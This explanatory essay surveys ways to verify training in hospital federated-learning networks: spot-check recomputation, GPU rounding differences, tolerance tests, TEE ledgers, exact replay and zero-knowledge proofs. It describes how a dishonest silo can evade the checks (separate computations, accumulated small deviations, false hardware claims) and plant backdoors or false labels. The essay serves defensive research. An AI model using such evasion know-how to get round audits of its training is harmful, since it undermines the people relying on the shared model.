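A hospital that takes 40 steps per round for 100 rounds takes 4,000 steps, so checking 5% means rerunning about 200. If the hospital alters one step in every round, the auditor has a 99.4% chance of checking at least one altered step. The auditor will probably miss an alteration made only once in the whole run, so the federation also needs norm bounding, which limits how much harm one altered step can do.

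These odds assume that the silo cannot predict which steps the auditor will pick. The hospital should send the server a hash of the parameters after every step, and the auditor should draw the sample only once the server has all the hashes. The auditor should also confirm that each step starts where the previous one ended and that the last step produces the update the hospital sent. Otherwise a hospital could show the auditor honest training and send the server a different update.

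*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how an auditor who reruns the whole training can quickly find the first wrong step. The auditor and the trainer each arrange their hashes in a tree, where each hash summarises the two below it. If the top hashes differ, they follow the difference down to a single step, which takes about 12 comparisons for 4,000 steps. A judge can then rerun that step to see who is right. A trainer that does not reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

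### Why honest computers disagree

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the 16-bit numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but the 16-bit format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

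Training adds up enormous numbers of products, and different processors add them in different orders. Most training runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs add a block of 16 products in two stages of eight, while the newer Hopper GPUs add all 16 at once and keep one more bit of precision. Both methods are legitimate, but their results can differ in the last digits.

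The differences grow during training because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with identical software, data order and seed. Repeated runs on one type matched exactly, but models trained on different types diverged. An exact hash cannot distinguish rounding errors from deliberate tampering, because even one rounding error changes it completely.

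### A gradient test with a tolerance

One solution is to set a tolerance, the numerical difference an auditor accepts between two honest runs of the same computation. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) uses a tolerance in a test for cross-silo federations. In each round, the server sends every silo a secret batch of 16 examples. The silo computes the gradient for that batch on the model it received and returns a fingerprint of the gradient, which the server compares with its own fingerprint.

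To make the fingerprint, the silo rounds the numbers in the gradient to multiples of 1% of their average size. It then divides the numbers into blocks of 256 and hashes each block. The mismatch is the share of blocks whose hashes differ.

| Comparison | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Two machines with the same processor architecture and operating system | 0.0042 |
| Different operating systems | 0.0208 |
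| Different processor architectures | 0.0250 |
| Both different | 0.0321 |
| Tolerance | 0.05 |
| Model altered by an attacker | 0.89 |
| Honest GPU against CPU | 0.016 to 0.868 |

The first four rows come from two Apple laptops and two Linux servers with matching software. Exact hashes of the whole gradient differed between every pair of machines with different hardware, but the mismatch stayed below the tolerance. The last row shows why Kuehne-Schlinkert requires silos to compute the answer on an ordinary central processor (CPU). In the worst case, the result from an honest silo's GPU looked almost the same as the result from a tampered model. The requirement is easy to meet, since even an old CPU can process 16 examples.

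In the main experiment, on CIFAR-10 photographs, the test detected the attacker in all 48 cases and flagged none of the 320 honest cases. The lowest mismatch for an attacker was 0.65. These attackers altered their copy of the model to extract information about other silos' data, not to poison the shared model.

The simulated silos all ran on one computer, where the honest mismatch was zero, so the absence of false alarms is little evidence about hospitals with different machines. In the test on four separate machines, the mismatch for the worst pair reached about two thirds of the tolerance. A federation should measure its own members' machines first. Kuehne-Schlinkert found that the drift depends on the type of machine and its software and repeats exactly, so one measurement should remain valid until a member upgrades its hardware or software.

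The test shows which model a silo evaluated on the server's examples, but not which records the silo trained on or how it produced its update. A hospital with false labels would pass, as would one that tampered with its update afterwards. Kuehne-Schlinkert also reports that a silo can defeat the test by keeping the computation it reports separate from the one it tampers with. The test caught none of 48 such cases. A stricter tolerance would not help, because the answers were identical to an honest silo's.

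The server also timed each silo's answer, since secret extra work might delay it, but this check was unreliable. When Kuehne-Schlinkert repeated identical runs on an idle computer, the number of false alarms varied from 0 to 4 in 16 honest cases. Comparing each silo's response times with its own earlier ones would be fairer to hospitals with slow hardware, but it never caught an attacker who did the extra work from the start.

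### Limiting the total deviation

A tolerance lets a dishonest silo make small changes that can add up. Suppose the auditor accepts a difference of 0.01 in a parameter at each step, because rounding on different processors sometimes causes a difference that large. Rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but a dishonest silo could add 0.01 in the same direction every time. This would shift the parameter by 10 over 1,000 steps without failing the check at any step.

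*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) limits this total with a running ledger. Its design relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that can prove to others which program it runs. In a process called attestation, the processor signs a hash of the program and the recipient checks the signature, so even the computer's owner cannot swap the program unnoticed. An unprotected GPU does most of the computing, and a TEE in the CPU checks a sample of its work.

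After each step, the GPU sends its gradient to the TEE, which rejects any gradient whose norm exceeds a fixed limit. The TEE then decides at random whether to recompute the gradient, typically for 10% of steps. It makes this choice only after it has received the gradient, so the GPU's operator cannot behave well just for the checks. The outcome of a check depends on the size of the difference:

- If the difference is small, the TEE adds it to the ledger and stops the training once the total exceeds a limit.
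- If it is larger, the TEE recomputes the gradient with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. If the GPU's gradient is close enough to this more precise result, the TEE accepts it but counts the event, and stops the training after too many of them.
- If it is still too large, the TEE stops the training immediately.

The ledger records only about a tenth of the deviations, but that is enough to limit their total. The more an operator deviates over the whole run, the more the ledger records, and a large total will almost certainly exceed the limit. Ge and colleagues measure the total in units of the largest gradient the TEE accepts in one step. When the TEE checked 10% of steps, their limit was 9.5 units for GPT-2 language models, 5.5 for RoBERTa language models and 2.5 for an image model. The chance that a run exceeds its limit and still passes is at most 5%. With the same ledger settings, checking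 only 5% of steps raised the image model's limit to about 5 units.

On GPT-2, an operator can therefore gain about as much from deviations within the tolerance as from nine and a half full-strength malicious steps. The TEE catches a step that deviates by more than the tolerance only if it checks that step. If it checks 10% of steps, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 such deviations.

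Checking 10% of steps added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time of the language models, and checking 15% added up to 30.2%. Checking slowed the image model more, with 5% of steps adding 30.6%. Training the language models entirely inside the CPU's protected area would have taken an estimated 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary GPU training, based on a few timed steps. The protected area had 64 virtual processors and 512 gigabytes of memory, and some hospitals would have to buy that hardware.

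Ge and colleagues wanted to verify that a single company adds the noise it has promised for privacy, not to detect poisoning. The company may be tempted to leave the noise out because it lowers accuracy. In their experiments, up to 50 dishonest steps brought little gain in accuracy, so they accept a small number of them. That reasoning does not apply to a hospital that wants to plant a backdoor. The limits hold for any altered gradient, but nobody has measured how many units a backdoor needs. The unit also depends on a cap on each example's gradient. Their privacy method requires this cap, but a federation using plain FedAvg would have to add it.

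Mixed hardware makes the ledger harder to set up. Each combination of GPU and TEE needs its own tolerance, so ten hospitals with different equipment could need ten calibrations, and a new type of GPU requires new measurements. A malicious hospital could inflate its tolerance by supplying bad measurements, so the auditor should take the measurements itself, on its own similar equipment. There is also little evidence on false alarms, because Ge and colleagues estimated the rate on only one training run that they had not used for calibration.

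### Matching two runs exactly

Srivastava and colleagues make both runs produce the same numbers, so the auditor doesn't need a tolerance when comparing them. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the tiny differences between GPUs. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a midpoint, and the auditor copies that choice where its own rounding might differ.

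With this method, full training runs matched exactly across the three types of GPU, both for an image network with 23 million parameters and for a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed records took up 18 to 96 megabytes per step, or about 70 to 380 gigabytes for a hospital's 4,000 steps.

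A dishonest trainer could falsify these records, but the effect would be small. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, and each correction is a choice between two neighbouring numbers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to future work.

Badash and colleagues' method requires nothing extra from the trainer. They worked out how several NVIDIA GPUs order and round their additions, then wrote programs that reproduce the results on a CPU. All 100,000 random test multiplications matched to the last bit. An auditor would not need to own the GPU the hospital used, only to know which one it was.

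Reproducing a GPU's results in this way is slow. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds. One training step of a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 4,000 word pieces involves roughly 1,250 multiplications of that size, so rerunning it would take 14 to 18 hours. The programs also cover only matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs, not whole models. They do not yet include convolution, the main operation in many image networks, so they cannot audit a typical X-ray model.

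### A tolerance for every operation

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, set a separate tolerance for each operation in a model, such as one matrix multiplication. They ran each model on four types of GPU, measured how far the results differed and tripled those differences as a margin. If a checker disputes a result, the two sides divide the computation into parts and find the first part where their results differ by more than the tolerance. They repeat this until one operation remains, which takes about 11 rounds of halving for the language model BERT-large. A small committee can then rerun that operation and vote.

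Their experiments show that attacks can succeed when the tolerance is too wide. Simulated attackers altered intermediate results, within the tolerance, to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. The attacks never succeeded against the measured tolerances. When the tolerance was instead the largest rounding error that could theoretically occur, they succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large. With a tighter, statistical version of that limit, the highest success rate was 2.4%, on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3.

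The measured tolerances also caused no false disputes on 1,000 honest inputs, and the settings needed for the checks slowed the Qwen3 model by only 0.3%. But these experiments tested single answers from finished models. Yao and colleagues outline, but did not test, an extension to training in which the two sides first find the disputed step and then the operation within it. Small permitted changes could accumulate over thousands of training steps, so a federation would need something like the ledger as well.

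For a federation with different GPUs, the method of Srivastava and colleagues has the best evidence, because they tested it on complete training runs. Hospitals would have to accept slower training and let an auditor use their records. The auditor could bring a computer to the hospital and leave it there afterwards, so that no patient data leaves the building.

### Proving the training cryptographically

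A zero-knowledge proof of training would show an auditor that a silo followed the agreed procedure without revealing the silo's records. Yao and colleagues note that most such systems convert the computation to whole numbers. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every processor, so the proof needs no tolerance for rounding. But the silo then has to train with whole numbers too, or the proof will describe a slightly different computation from the one the silo ran.

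Proving training is much harder than proving one answer from a finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training takes far more computation, often involves randomness and builds each step on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a proof system for neural networks, takes about 15 minutes per step on the image network VGG-11. At that rate, a hospital's 4,000 steps would take about six weeks. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes per step for Kaizen and 6 seconds to train and audit the same step with their own method.

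Training is easier to prove for small adapters. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step of adapter training took 17 to 31 seconds and 24 to 38 gigabytes of memory, depending on the adapter's rank. The recipient could verify the proof in about 8 milliseconds. At these rates, proving 4,000 steps would take 19 to 35 hours, which a hospital could spread over several nights.

Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove every training step. The trainer first commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses test texts, so the trainer cannot tailor the model to them. Proofs for the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training lasted. This could help when secure aggregation prevents the server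 from testing a silo's model directly. But a backdoored model can also score well on ordinary texts, and the proof does not cover how the silo trained it.

### Protected hardware in a mixed federation

If a silo trains entirely inside a TEE, the server can confirm which training program ran, which is stronger evidence than a hash that the hospital reports itself. The server could also confirm that the same program produced both the update and the answer to the gradient test, so a silo could not pass the test with a separate computation.

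Support varies widely between processors, according to Ge and colleagues.

| Processor | Protected training |
|---|---|
| CPUs with AMD SEV or Intel TDX | Available on ordinary servers, but slow |
| NVIDIA B200 | Full support |
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | Supported, but encrypted transfers slow training substantially |
| NVIDIA V100, A100 and RTX 4090 | None |

Requiring every member to use a B200 would shut out hospitals with older equipment. A federation could instead require a CPU with a TEE at every silo and let each member use it as suits its hardware. Hospitals with a B200 could train entirely under protection, while those with older GPUs could use spot checks and a ledger. For a small model, the CPU might be enough. Training an image model on CIFAR-10 inside the TEE took 20 times as long as on a GPU, but at that rate a nightly training run that takes ten minutes on a GPU would still take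 only three hours and 20 minutes.

These options do not give equal protection. A malicious hospital that owns a B200 could claim to have only an RTX 4090 so that it faces spot checks instead of full protection. The federation should therefore make the spot checks strict enough that it would accept them from every member.

A TEE also depends on a trustworthy manufacturer and on the key inside the chip staying secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that extracting the key from even one GPU could destroy all the guarantees. The risk is greater when the possible attacker owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed. A federation can limit the damage by registering each member's processor and accepting attestations only from registered processors. A thief with a stolen key could then impersonate only one hospital, and norm bounding and the median would still limit that hospital's influence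 on the model.

If the server combines the updates inside a TEE to hide them from its operator, the members can also use attestation to confirm which aggregation rule the server applied. Combining ten updates takes far less computation than training a model, so a CPU would usually be fast enough.

### When the training is correct and the data are false

Recomputation and attestation, like zero-knowledge proofs, cannot expose a hospital that trains correctly on false labels. An auditor who reruns a step uses the same labels and gets the same result, and a TEE's attestation passes because the hospital ran the right program.

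Verification still removes the attacker's stronger options. A hospital that has to train correctly cannot enlarge its update or set it to arbitrary values, so it has to poison the model through its data. The median withstood simple label-flipping in Tertulino and colleagues' experiment, but a backdoor in the training data could be harder to stop, because the hospital's other records can be entirely correct.

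Inspecting the data inside the silo would address part of this problem, especially when combined with recomputation. An inspector who only looks at records cannot know whether the hospital trained on them. If the hospital commits to its dataset before training and the auditor reruns sampled steps using records from that dataset, the hospital cannot show clean records and train on others.

A TEE could also run an automatic data check, such as the filter in *ProtegoFed*. If the filter were part of the attested program, a malicious silo could not skip it unnoticed. The filter could still miss some poison, and an attacker might design false records to get past it.

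Some data obey rules that a program can test. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) applies such tests to water plants, whose sensor readings must be consistent with the physical process. A plant proves in zero knowledge that 32 rows sampled from a batch of 1,024 follow the rules. The proof took 12 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of memory, and the server verified it in 0.29 seconds. When attackers adapted their false data to the rules, only 0.68% of the checks still failed, and the data kept part of their harmful effect.

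X-rays are harder to check in this way because no physical law connects an image to the label "healthy". An inspector could compare the labels with other hospital records, for example by checking whether patients labeled healthy were treated for pneumonia. That could expose someone who can change only the labels, but someone who also controls the treatment records could make them match the labels.

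Auditors can also check properties of a dataset without seeing it. In ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the trainer commits to its data and model and proves that it trained the model on those data. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the data. For example, they might ask each hospital for the share of images from each make of scanner that it labelled healthy. An unusually high share for one make at one hospital could indicate a backdoor, or it could mean that the hospital uses that scanner mainly for routine screening, so someone would have to look at the images to find out.
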